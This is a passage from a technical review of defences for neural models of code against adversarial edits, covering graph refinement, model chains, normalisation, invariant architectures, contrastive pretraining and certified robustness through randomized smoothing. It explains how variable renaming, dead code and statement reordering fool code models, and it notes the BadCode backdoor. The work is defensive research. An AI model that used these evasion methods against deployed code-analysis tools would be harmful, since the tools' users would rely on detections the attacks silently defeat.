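The procedure for a single model first trains the network without attacks but with the option to abstain. This quickly gives a rough idea of which cases the network can answer confidently. The solver then picks the edge features to keep, and the procedure deletes all other edges from the training graphs. Adversarial training on the smaller graphs continues from the current weights. The new network gives new gradient scores, so the solver runs again. The loop ends when refinement no longer shortens the list of features, and the procedure then sets the confidence threshold.

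Adversarial training and refinement probably help each other. An ordinary network may rely on a distant variable name, which gives that name a high score, so refinement keeps the path to it. Adversarial training makes the name less useful as a clue, so its score should fall and the next refinement can cut the path. Cutting paths reduces the attacker's options from S(x), all permitted versions of the program, to S(α(x)), the versions that still look different after the edges are removed. *Robust Models for Source Code* (Bielik, 2020) presents this reduction as the main purpose of refinement.

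Reducing the graph can greatly cut the number of possible renamings. If a program has 40 variables and each could take any of 1,000 names, there are 10^120 combinations. If only two of the variables can reach the predicted node, a million combinations remain. For some predictions, the remaining graph is small enough to check every permitted renaming. Reducing the graph also helps with structural edits such as added code, which a gradient can't guide.

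Letting the network abstain on hard cases also allows more edges to be removed. If it had to label every case, it would need distant and unreliable clues for the hard ones, and most edges would have to stay to keep the loss about the same.

### A chain of models

Different predictions need different parts of the program. To predict what `parseInt` returns, a model needs the function's name and perhaps the fact that the call has two arguments, which Bielik and Vechev write as `parseInt(_, _)`. To predict the type of the second argument, it also needs the argument itself, as in `parseInt(_, radix)`. A single rule for both predictions would either keep edges the first doesn't need, making that prediction easier to attack, or drop edges the second needs.

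Bielik and Vechev therefore train several models in sequence. The first makes predictions where its confidence is high and abstains on the other cases. The training procedure adds the model's predictions to the program graphs, removes the predicted cases from the data, and trains a new model on the rest. Each new model learns its own list of edges. Training stops when a new model abstains on every remaining case.

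In the running example, an early model labels the call to `parseInt` as a number. A later model, which has to label `v` in `v = parseInt(...)`, can learn that both sides of an assignment have the same type and read the answer from the graph. This rule is much safer to rely on than the name `v`, and it works for any function whose return type an earlier model has found. Bielik and Vechev compare this chain of models to traditional program analysis, which applies a set of rules repeatedly until no new facts appear.

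In the first draft of the paper, when the target accuracy was 99%, a single model answered 18% of the test cases and a chain of twelve models answered 39%.

A chain also creates a weakness, because later models use earlier predictions as if they were correct. If an attacker makes an early model label `parseInt` wrongly, the mistake can spread to `v` and to everything computed from `v`. Strict thresholds make such mistakes rare, but an attacker can more easily force an early model to abstain, which also removes information that later models were trained to use.

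If a tool must always give an answer, the last model in the chain has to label all the remaining cases, however uncertain it is. Bielik and Vechev's published code trains a chain of up to eight models, which takes several hours. An ordinary LSTM trains on the same data in about two minutes on one graphics card.

### Results when the model must always answer

The table sets the full method beside the final paper's earlier robustness figures for two of the graph networks, in percent.

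| Training | GGNN | GNT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial training alone | 57.9 | 50.0 |
| Full method | 67.0 | 62.3 |

The full method improved robustness by 9.1 points for GGNN and 12.3 for GNT on top of adversarial training. For GNT, that is almost five times the gain from adversarial training alone. GGNN's accuracy on unaltered code was 87.7%, about a point higher than with ordinary training.

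According to the log published with the code, GGNN got 3,087 of 25,120 predictions wrong before any attack, and the search turned another 5,214 from right to wrong, leaving 16,819 that stayed right. About 76% of the correct answers therefore survived the attack, compared with 67% after adversarial training alone and 60% after ordinary training. An attacker with no access to the model's weights could still break almost a quarter of its correct answers by trying random edits.

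The first draft reports a much higher robustness of 83.8% for the full method. Its evaluation used only 230 changes per case, compared with 1,300 in the final version, and differed in other ways. An LSTM that was about 4% robust in the draft was 45% robust in the final version, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

### What produced the gain

None of the reported experiments isolates the effect of refinement. The full method also lets models abstain while the chain is being built and passes answers from one model to the next, and either could account for part of the gain. Passing on answers seems especially likely to help, because it gives later models information that the comparison models lacked.

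The first draft contains some evidence that refinement matters. In its strictest experiment, which allowed no mistakes, GNT with abestention and adversarial training but the complete graph answered only 2.0% of the cases, and 29% of those answers stayed correct under every change tried. With refinement and the chain added, it answered 24.1%, and 96% of those answers stayed correct. Both were added at once, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The single model that answered 18% of cases probably used a refined graph as well, which would suggest that the chain isn't responsible for the whole improvement. However, its target accuracy was 99% instead of 100%, and even a small relaxation can let a model answer many more cases.

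A cleaner test would train the same chain on complete graphs. Another would delete the same number of edges at random, to find out whether it matters which edges are removed or only how many.

The comparison also has smaller problems. The results for ordinary and adversarial training are medians of three runs, while the published command for the full method runs it once. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since the standard deviation of robustness between adversarially trained runs was about 1.5 points for GGNN and 0.5 for GNT, though a chain of eight models may vary more. The test sets may also have differed, since the published log for the full method covers 25,120 predictions and an example log for an LSTM covers 121,153. If the comparison models were tested on the larger set, some of the gain may come from the choice of programs.

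Bielik and Vechev also searched for harmful changes at random, although they describe how gradients could guide the search. Yefet and colleagues fooled another GGNN about ten times as often when they used gradients to choose names as when they changed names at random, so the 67.0% figure would probably fall under a stronger attack.

The improvement over adversarial training might be more reliable than the figure itself. The search skips places that can't reach the predicted node, so it has fewer places to try on a refined graph, and its 1,300 attempts cover a larger share of the changes that could matter than they do on a complete graph. The search may therefore have overestimated the robustness of the comparison models by more than that of the refined ones. Settling this would require running a gradient attack on both.

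### Other ways to build a sparse graph

People can also decide in advance which parts of a program the network receives. *LambdaNet*, another type predictor for TypeScript, runs a lightweight program analysis and builds a graph of type variables. Its edges represent logical constraints, such as that two variables must share a type, and information about names and usage. Most of the program's text never reaches the network. Bielik and Vechev expected this design to be quite robust. However, it needs an expert who knows which relations matter for types, and a graph built for types would help little in finding a misused variable. The graph also keeps some information about names, so a renaming could still cause wrong predictions.

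Another option is to learn the edges and the network's weights together, without a separate solver. Bielik and Vechev describe a variant of this kind by Korbinian Abstreiter, who worked on it in a student project with Bielik at ETH Zurich, *Improving Robustness for Models of Code via Sparse Graph Neural Networks*. Methods of this family generally give each edge e a gate z_e, which is 1 if the edge is open and 0 if it is closed, and minimise

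J(θ, x, z, y) + λ · Σ_e z_e.

The second term adds λ for every open gate. With λ = 0.01, an edge is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.01. A gate that is either fully open or fully closed gives no useful gradient, so training usually uses random gates that can also take values in between.

Learning the gates this way directly measures an edge's effect on the loss, whereas the flow problem relies on gradient scores and paths. It would also avoid alternating between the solver and training. But the gates have to be local, like the rules in the flow method. If a gate depends on node vectors that have been through several rounds of message passing, a distant renaming can open or close it, and the network again depends on the whole file.

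### Edits that still get through

The protection is strongest against renaming, because a new name doesn't change the shape of the graph, while added code can create new paths. In the small example, the rule keeps edges from D nodes to B nodes and from B nodes to A nodes. If an attacker can attach a new D node to node 3, its contents will flow to node 1 along edges that the rule keeps. A rule based on edge features can't distinguish the new node from node 6.

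Something similar can happen with `parseInt(_, _)`. JavaScript ignores extra arguments to `parseInt`, so a call with three arguments still returns a number, and Bielik and Vechev allowed this change. A model that counts the arguments would get `parseInt(_, _, _)` as input, which may never have appeared in its training data. Dead code that mentions `v` also adds a new use of `v`, and if the rule keeps edges between uses of the same variable, the dead code can influence the prediction for the original use. Adversarial training has to deal with these cases because refinement can't rule them out.

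The flow method leaves out the predicted node's own score because no edge is involved, so refinement never removes that node's name from the network's input. This matters for the parameter `hex`, which the model labelled as a number after it was renamed `color`. Deleting edges around the parameter might make the prediction worse, because the network would have less evidence to weigh against a misleading name. The model has to learn to give the name less weight, find better evidence along the remaining edges, or abstain.

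It is uncertain how well the idea would carry over to other tasks. An expression's type often follows from a few nearby nodes, which suits an approach that looks for a small relevant region. But a method's name depends on what its whole body does, and a security flaw may involve a check in one place and a memory access in another, so a refined graph for those tasks might have to keep most of its edges. The approach also needs a graph neural network. Bielik and Vechev say it doesn't support recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which pass information through the entire sequence and have no edges to delete.

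Even when refinement finds exactly the right region, an attacker can rewrite the code inside it. Changing `x > 0` to `0 < x` there gives the network a different graph with the same meaning, and deleting edges elsewhere does not prevent this. Bielik's talk lists normalisation as a possible next technique, which would turn both versions into the same form before they reach the network.

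## Representations that treat equivalent programs alike

Once normalisation has rewritten two equivalent programs into the same standard form, the network receives the same input for both and must give the same answer, whatever its weights are. Here is a short Python function:

```
def check(items, limit):
    total = sum(items)
    return total > limit
```

An attacker renames its variables:

```
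def check(colour, page):
    hex = sum(colour)
    return hex > page
```

A normaliser that numbers parameters and local variables in order of appearance turns both versions into this:

```
def check(v0, v1):
    v2 = sum(v0)
    return v2 > v1
```

Renaming these variables can no longer change the prediction. But an attacker could still change the last line of the original to `return limit < total`. The function would give the same result for any list of whole numbers, but the normaliser would produce `return v1 < v2`, and the network's prediction may change. If a new rule flipped every `<`, the attacker could write `return total - limit > 0` instead. No list of rules can cover every such rewrite, because program equivalence is undecidable.

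### Normalising a programmer's style

Wang and colleagues used normalisation to protect models that identify the author of a C++ file, the task on which their adversarial training took over 20 days. They normalised all the training files, trained on the results, and normalised each new file before making a prediction.

Their theory treats programs as points, with an arrow from one to another if a permitted transformation turns the first into the second. A model withstands any sequence of transformations exactly when it gives the same answer for every program in a connected group. An ideal normaliser would therefore pick one program from each group and replace all the others with it. The groups can grow exponentially with the number of transformations, so Wang and colleagues wrote an approximate normaliser, FastNorm. It adds up 16 features of a file, such as the number of `for` loops and of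 C-style input and output calls, and applies rewrites that lower the total until none is left. For example, it turns `for` loops into `while` loops but never the reverse. Each rewrite lowers the total by at least one, so the number of rewrites cannot exceed the starting total.

The attack can choose from 42 transformations, and FastNorm covers 35 of them. The other seven include moving a function's code into its caller and copying another programmer's naming habits. In a later paper, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues also tested attackers who run the normaliser themselves while planning their changes. The table gives the percentage of files whose author the model identified correctly.

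| Model | No attack | 35 changes, normaliser ignored | 35 changes, normaliser taken into account | All 42 changes, normaliser taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary training | 88.4 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| LSTM, normalisation | 78.7 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 49.9 |
| Random forest, ordinary training | 90.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| Random forest, normalisation | 76.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 37.3 |

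Normalisation did far better than adversarial training under every attack, and normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Normalisation also worked with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradients for adversarial training to use.

The guarantee applies to an ideal normaliser, which would make the first two columns of results equal. With FastNorm, the LSTM lost 5 points, so some altered files still had a different form from the original after normalisation. FastNorm's designers also took its rules from the attack's own list, an advantage that a real defender might lack. An attack that started from normalised files and used all 42 transformations cut the LSTM's accuracy to 49.9%. In the first paper, an attack that used the same 42 but didn't start from normalised files left it at 71.5%, so a test that ignores the normaliser can make this defence look much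 stronger than it is.

Some transformations are better handled by adversarial training than by normalisation. The later paper shows this for malware detectors whose input is a list of the Windows functions that a program calls. An attacker can replace a call with an equivalent one or add calls that the program doesn't need. Replacements are easy to normalise, and Wang and colleagues merged nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions into one feature each. But adding calls to a nearly empty program could make it resemble either malware or a harmless tool, so a normaliser that ignored all additions would have to treat malware and harmless tools alike. They therefore used adversarial training for additions. The detector that combined both methods missed 5.0% of malware without an attack and 5.5% under attack. A detector with adversarial training alone missed 5.8% and 27.9%, and an undefended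 detector missed all the malware under attack. The combined detector raised false alarms on 11.9% of harmless programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended one.

### What a name is worth

On unaltered files, normalisation lowered the LSTM's accuracy by about 10 points and the random forest's by about 14, because it also erases part of the programmer's style. Wang's group left names unchanged because they thought erasing them would hide too much of what identifies an author.

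Names are evidence in other tasks too. Suppose a type predictor has to label the parameter of 200 functions with identical bodies. In 100 of them the parameter is called `title`, and 90 are strings and 10 are numbers. In the other 100 it is called `count`, and the proportions are reversed. A model that uses the name is right 90% of the time. If a normaliser replaces both names with `v0`, the functions are indistinguishable, and the model can be right only 50% of the time.

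An attacker who can rename the parameter reverses the comparison. The model that uses names is then always wrong, because the attacker can pick whichever name leads to the wrong label, while the model with normalised input is still right 50% of the time. Wang's group proved that, if the attacker can undo every transformation that the normaliser removes, normalising does not lower the best accuracy achievable under attack. Renaming meets this condition. The loss of accuracy from erasing names therefore falls on ordinary users, whose variable names are usually accurate.

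Results in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2020) suggest how much information names contain. A version of the type predictor DeepTyper that received only a variable's name got 28.9% of TypeScript types right, while DeepTyper with the whole file got 51.7%. Erasing names wouldn't necessarily lower accuracy by 28.9 points, since the surrounding code often contains the same information.

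### Building the invariance into the network

A network can also be designed so that certain rewrites cannot affect its output. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for statement order. Swapping `x = 2` and `y = 4` does not change what the program does, because neither statement uses the other's result, but a model that reads code from top to bottom may give a different answer after the swap.

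Their network, SymC, is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its main operation is self-attention, which replaces the vector of each element i in the input with a weighted average over all elements j:

e′_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, where w_ij = softmax_j( q_i · k_j + d_ij ).

The network computes the vectors q, k and v from the embeddings, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The number d_ij describes how elements i and j are related. Transformers usually also use each element's position in the text, so moving a statement changes the result. But without any information about order, a network couldn't distinguish `x = 2; y = x` from `y = x; x = 2`.

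SymC takes d_ij from the program dependence graph instead. This graph has an edge from one statement to another if the first must run before the second, for example because the second uses a value that the first computes. In `a = 2; b = 4; return a * b`, both assignments must come before the `return`, but neither depends on the other, so swapping them doesn't change the score of any pair of statements. Each statement therefore keeps the same vector, and the two assignments' rows swap in the output, a property called equivariance. Averaging all the rows then gives one vector that doesn't depend on the order, which makes the final prediction invariant.

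Pei and colleagues proved that this holds for every rearrangement that leaves the dependence graph unchanged, whatever weights the network has learned. The guarantee depends on how accurately a program analysis can construct the graph. Their analysis conservatively treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it adds unnecessary edges. An extra edge can remove a symmetry, because two unconnected statements can swap places but an edge from one to the other prevents this. This contradicts their argument that a graph with extra edges has at least as many symmetries as the exact one. SymC's guarantee therefore covers only the harmless reorderings that the analysis can identify.

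In the main experiment, the models predicted function names. The table gives their F1 scores before and after random harmless reorderings, and the share of predictions that changed.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| CodeLlama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.8 | 20.6 | 31% |
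| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7% |

The reorderings changed many of the other models' predictions but hardly changed their scores, so they seem to have improved about as many answers as they made worse. An attacker would use only the harmful reorderings, and these models would then do worse than in the table. SymC would not do worse, as long as the attacker only reordered statements that the analysis identifies as independent. GGNN was the most stable of the other models, but its F1 score was close to zero.

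SymC achieved its higher score despite having only 68 million parameters and no pretraining. The invariance itself seems to help. On another task, predicting what kind of memory an instruction accesses, SymC scored 36% higher than a version of the same size that used ordinary positions, and 14.5% higher than a version that ignored order entirely.

SymC's built-in guarantee does not extend to edits it was not designed for, including renamed variables and rewritten loops. When Pei's group tested function naming on such edits, SymC beat GPT-4 by 16.1%, but CodeLlama beat SymC by 10%. They attribute CodeLlama's lead to its training on natural language, which is useful for choosing names.

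#### Networks that ignore renaming

Pei and colleagues point out that renaming fits the same theory, because it rearranges the vocabulary as reordering rearranges statements, but they did not build renaming symmetry into SymC. A network could have this symmetry if it gave every local variable the same starting vector and used edges to mark which occurrences belong to the same variable. If π is a renaming and f is the network, a type predictor should satisfy f(π(x)) = f(x). A network that fills a blank with the right variable should satisfy f(π(x)) = π(f(x)), because its answer is a name and must change too.

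Such a network would lose the information in names, as a normaliser does, but it would avoid a weakness of numbered variables. In the function at the start of this section, adding `unused = 0` before the first line of the body turns `v2` into `v3`, so an attacker can still influence the names that reach the network. Shared starting vectors have no numbers to shift, although the extra statement would still change the network's input.

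Adding and deleting code don't fit the theory, because the theory requires every transformation to be reversible. A deleted line of dead code can't be recovered from the remaining program.

### Pulling equivalent programs together

Contrastive pretraining encourages invariance through the loss. Jain and colleagues' system, ContraCode, trains an encoder, a network that turns a whole program into one vector. It learns to give two versions of the same program similar vectors and to keep different programs apart. The loss for one program is

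loss = −log [ exp(q · k⁺ / t) / ( exp(q · k⁺ / t) + Σ exp(q · k⁻ / t) ) ],

where q is the program's vector, k⁺ is the vector of an equivalent version, and the k⁻ are the vectors of other programs. The number t controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Suppose t is 0.1, the equivalent version has a similarity of 0.9 to the program, and two other programs each have a similarity of 0.5. The loss is then 0.04. If the equivalent version's similarity drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 1.10. Without the other programs in the loss, an encoder could make all equivalent versions match perfectly by giving every program the same vector.

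Jain and colleagues generated up to 20 versions of each of 1.8 million JavaScript methods. Ten of their eleven transformations, such as renaming variables, removing dead code and computing constants in advance, preserve behaviour. The eleventh deletes random lines.

They then tested whether the vectors could be used to identify programs that solve the same problem, using 274 solutions to 33 programming exercises. The score is the chance that a matching pair has more similar vectors than a non-matching pair, so guessing would give 50%. The attacker tried 4 or 16 randomly altered versions of one program in each pair and kept the most damaging one.

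| Pretraining | No attack | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Filling in hidden tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

Contrastive pretraining helped a lot under attack, but the score still fell by 17 points after only 16 tries, even though the attacker used the same kinds of transformations as the training. The loss rewards similar vectors for equivalent programs on average over the training set. It doesn't guarantee that a new program and its variants will have matching vectors, so an attacker can search for the variants whose vectors differ most.

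Pretraining by filling in hidden tokens, the standard method for such models, improved the score on unaltered code but removed most of the robustness. This objective conflicts to some extent with the contrastive one, because a network needs to retain names and exact wording to fill in a missing token, but lowers the contrastive loss by discarding them.

#### Which changes the training covers

*ContraBERT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also combined the two goals, starting from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. It used five transformations of the code and four of its comments. Contrastive training alone reduced the CodeBERT version's accuracy at translating Java into C# to 34.6%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary CodeBERT. Training with both goals brought it back to 59.0%, and accuracy at detecting defects rose from 62.1% to 64.2%.

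To measure robustness, they took programs that each model had correctly matched with others solving the same problem, and renamed up to eight variables in them at random. CodeBERT still matched about 40% of its programs correctly, and the new version matched 65%. When they left variable renaming out of the pretraining but kept the other eight transformations, the new version's figure fell to 29%. It stayed at or above 61% when they left out any one of the others instead.

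The model's robustness to renaming thus came almost entirely from training on renaming. Without that training, it may even have become more fragile to renaming than the original CodeBERT, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of programs. A likely reason is that most of the other transformations keep the variable names, so the model can easily recognise two versions of the same program by their shared names.

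#### Choosing the hardest version

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) also searches during pretraining for an adversarial version of each program, the one whose vector differs most from the original's. The encoder learns to match the original with a randomly altered version, and the randomly altered version with the adversarial one.

Fine-tuning removed most of the encoder's advantage over ContraCode. When the encoder's weights stayed fixed and only the part that writes summaries of Python code was trained, the F1 score under attack was 19.1, compared with 15.5 for ContraCode. The scores were 30.0 and 29.0 after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and 32.7 and 32.4 after standard adversarial training.

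Jia and colleagues therefore changed the fine-tuning as well. Their schedule generates adversarial programs once per pass through the data, instead of at every step, and trains on both the original and the altered programs. Compared with standard adversarial training of the same encoder, this raised the F1 score on Python from 33.0 to 42.1 on unaltered code and from 32.7 to 40.7 under attack. For Java, the gain under attack was smaller, from 36.1 to 38.8. The main comparison doesn't include ContraCode's encoder with the new schedule, so much of the improvement may have come from the fine-tuning alone. The attack was also mild, changing only one place in each program.

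SymC's invariance holds for any weights, so fine-tuning can't undo it in this way. Contrastive training, however, can use any transformation a program can carry out, including adding dead code, and it lets a model keep using names where they help. Against an attacker who can search, built-in invariance is much safer within the narrow range of transformations it covers. A tool that only has to handle ordinary edits may gain more from the wider range that contrastive training covers.

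### Do large models track behaviour or names?

None of these methods is standard in today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of ordinary code. Researchers have recently tested whether such models nevertheless represent what code does, often by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used probes to identify a variable's role, such as counting steps or keeping the best value found so far. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' ranking score by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, so the models represent more than the name. But the experiment left all other names and comments in place, and those may have revealed the role.

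The probes did worse when the behaviour changed. Vasson and colleagues made small edits so that a variable no longer had its original role. The probes scored the original program higher than the edited one 81 to 88% of the time, but still classified 68 to 71% of the edited programs as containing the role. A representation can therefore be stable under renaming and still miss a change in behaviour, just as the vulnerability detectors of Risse and Böhme failed to recognise that developers had fixed a flaw.

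Misleading names are harder for models to ignore than neutral ones. *TypeProbe* (2026) found that probes could read the types of variables from two older models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama, even when the code didn't declare them. With adversarial names, the SantaCoder probe mistook integers for floating-point numbers, and the CodeLlama probe made the opposite mistake more often. Strings were less affected. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work on models like CodeBERT in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. In its own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. If misleading names are worse than none, replacing all names with neutral ones would limit the damage an attacker can do, but it would also remove the information in accurate names.

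Invariance to renaming probably reduces performance most on tasks about a program's purpose. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* also cites a study in which performance on such tasks fell severely without meaningful names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which consistently renamed local variables without changing program behaviour, likewise concludes that using informative names is in tension with invariance to renaming.

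The same tension appears in models built to turn code into vectors. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, compared 14 of them on two kinds of task: recognising what a program does, such as which algorithm it uses, and recognising how it was written, such as who wrote it. Models that kept more information about style and structure tended to generalise less well across programs with the same function. Models that were about equally good at finding related code could react very differently to the same behaviour-preserving edit, so a high score in code search is not evidence of robustness.

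## What can be proved about a model's robustness

Testing a model with attacks gives an upper limit on its robustness, since a better search may find more harmful changes. Certificates give a lower limit. Each is a proof that no change in a stated set can alter the model's answer for a given program. If attacks change the model's answer on five of ten programs and certificates cover three others, true robustness is between 30% and 50%. For the remaining two programs, either the search missed an attack or the proof method was too weak. A certificate usually comes with a certified radius, the largest number of changes for which it holds.

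SymC's invariance to statement order is also proven, but it comes from the network's design and covers only reorderings. Certified robustness usually means a guarantee calculated separately for each input to a network of ordinary design.

### Trying every renaming, or bounding them all at once

Bielik and Vechev described two ways to get such guarantees for code in 2020 but carried out neither. One is to try every permitted renaming, which is feasible when representation refinement leaves few enough names. The result is exact, but only for that program and that list of names. The list can be complete if the network looks up whole names in a fixed vocabulary and treats all others as "unknown", because the number of different inputs is then finite. No list can be complete for a network that reads names letter by letter, and nobody can list all the dead code that an attacker might add.

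The other route is interval bound propagation, which *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied to English text. The method encloses the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes in one region, then calculates lower and upper bounds on each value in the network, layer by layer. If the correct label's score is higher than every other score even in the worst case within those bounds, no permitted substitution can change the answer.

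The calculation is safe but often too pessimistic. Suppose a variable can have one of two names, with embeddings (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the right label's score exceeds its rival's by a − b + 1, where a and b are the two numbers in the embedding. The lead is 1 for both names, so the model is right with either. But interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each number, which is 0 to 2 for both, so it puts the lead between −1 and 3 and can't rule out a mistake.

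This slack tends to grow with every layer. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, point out that it makes the method hard to use on networks as large as BERT, the language model whose design CodeBERT follows. According to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, such methods also need a special training loss to keep the bounds tight, and their memory use grows with network size. Code would add another difficulty if the intervals treated each occurrence of a variable separately, because the proof would also have to cover programs in which only some occurrences had changed. Bielik and Vechev left open how to scale the method to realistic networks.

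### Voting on altered copies

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the majority answer, so it requires no calculations inside the network. If the alterations hide most of the names, an attacker who changes a few names can influence only the copies that still show at least one of them. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model's single answer.

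In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build EnBecome, which they present as the first system to establish certified robustness for neural models of code. EnBecome makes 100 copies of the input code. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in their names, changing every occurrence of a name in the same way. The parameter `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. The model classifies each copy, and EnBecome returns the most common label. EnBecome needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

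To find the radius, EnBecome counts the votes for the right label and calculates a lower limit p_low and an upper limit p_high on the share of all possible copies that would get that label. Each limit has a confidence of 99.9%. The answer counts as safe against r changed identifiers if

p_low − β · p_high > 0.5, where β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).

Here h is the number of identifiers in the program, k is the number left intact in each copy, and C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from h. The factor β is the chance that at least one of the r changed names is among those left intact. Han and colleagues also use k for the number of altered identifiers, but the formula makes sense only if k counts the intact ones.

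#### An example with seven identifiers

Suppose a function has seven identifiers, EnBecome alters six of them in each copy, and all 100 copies get the right label. If the true share of correctly labelled copies were p, the chance that all 100 are right would be p^100. Setting this to 0.001 gives p_low = 0.933, and p_high is practically 1. Since each copy leaves one name unchanged, β is r/7.

| Changed identifiers | Possible loss | Share of right votes left |
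|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.362 |

The certificate therefore reaches r = 3. More votes wouldn't extend it, because even a p_low of 1 would leave only 0.429 after four changes. For longer functions, the certified radius is larger but covers a smaller share of the names. For example, with 20 identifiers, two of them left intact, and another unanimous vote, the certificate reaches r = 4.

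Han and colleagues report a mean radius of 1.63 for CodeBERT on defect detection, where the average function has 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 on clone detection, where the average is 8.20. According to the abstract, the guarantee on defect detection covers up to 1.63 changes. But their algorithm raises r until the inequality fails and returns that value, and the answer is guaranteed only for fewer than r changes. In the example it would return 4. If the published averages use the returned values, each certified program is covered for one change fewer than its returned radius. They also report a different mean, 1.85, for CodeBERT on defect detection in their comparison of several models.

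### EnBecome under attack

Han and colleagues tested CodeBERT against two renaming attacks, MHM and ALERT, and against CODA, which also changes a program's structure. They compared EnBecome with SPACE and RoPGen, two defences that retrain the model. The table gives accuracy and the attacks' average success rate, both as percentages.

| Defence | Defects: accuracy | Defects: attack success | Clones: accuracy | Clones: attack success |
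|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86 | 42.43 | 96.72 | 21.51 |
| SPACE | 64.23 | 27.29 | 97.05 | 12.47 |
| RoPGen | 63.40 | 21.77 | 97.30 | 5.54 |
| EnBecome | 62.15 | 9.74 | 96.72 | 1.33 |

The paper reports an average attack success rate of 3.52% against RoPGen on clone detection, but its figures for the three attacks average 5.54%. EnBecome had the lowest success rate whichever average is used. The abstract also reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy on defect detection, but the results show a rise of 0.29 points.

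If the attack success rates count only programs that the model classified correctly before the attack, undefended CodeBERT is right about 36% of the time under attack on defect detection. Its accuracy under attack is 47% with SPACE, 50% with RoPGen and 56% with EnBecome. That is a large improvement, though 56% is still low for a yes-or-no question.

Adversarial names seem to lose much of their effect when misspelled. When EnBecome edited about 30% of the characters in each selected name, ALERT's success rate fell from 47.0% to 10.2%, and editing more characters lowered it only to 9.1%. A name such as `CPUArchState` may fool CodeBERT because of its exact spelling. But an attacker who knew about the vote could look for names that still mislead the model when misspelled. Han and colleagues describe a fixed set of adversarial programs for each dataset, which suggests that the attacks didn't search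 for names that could survive the vote. In that case, the figures probably overstate the protection.

EnBecome also weakened a backdoor attack called BadCode. The trigger's success rate fell from over 96% to 9.3% on clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% on defect detection.

#### Larger models

Han's group also applied EnBecome to four other models on defect detection, including two language models from 2023, StarCoder and CodeLlama. They used ALERT as the attack.

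| Model | Accuracy without → with EnBecome | ALERT's success without → with EnBecome | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 → 63.10 | 79.11 → 25.46 | 1.43 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 → 63.61 | 77.88 → 13.32 | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14 → 49.01 | 86.54 → 30.04 | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 → 45.75 | 68.74 → 28.65 | 1.02 |

Smoothing made the attack much less successful on all four models, but the results for the two language models are hard to interpret. Their accuracy was about 50% or lower on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change its answer. These experiments therefore don't show how smoothing would affect a large model that is good at the task.

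#### The cost of 100 answers

EnBecome took 0.724 seconds to classify one function for defects, compared with 0.015 seconds for SPACE and 0.010 for RoPGen. On clone detection it took 1.535 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the others. Han and colleagues consider this acceptable because EnBecome needs no training. Training for defect detection took 2,240 seconds for SPACE and 141,010 seconds (39 hours) for RoPGen.

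However, training happens only once, whereas EnBecome has to make new copies of every function. Making them for 1,000 test functions took 1,328 seconds. When that time is added to classification time, SPACE takes less time overall than EnBecome after about 1,100 functions, and RoPGen does after about 69,000. A service that scans whole repositories would soon pass both numbers. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 brought no further protection, so there is no reason to make more than 100.

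### Where the proof fails

The proof compares copies of the original program x with copies of the attacked program x′. In some copies, EnBecome leaves intact at least one of the names the attacker changed, and in the rest it alters all of them. The proof treats the copies in the second group as identical for x and x′, so the model must give both the same label and the attacker can't gain votes there.

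A misspelled name still resembles the original, so altering a name does not erase it. If an attacker renames `hex` to `color`, EnBecome may turn `hex` into `hx` and `color` into `colr`. The two copies of the program are then different inputs, and the model can label them differently.

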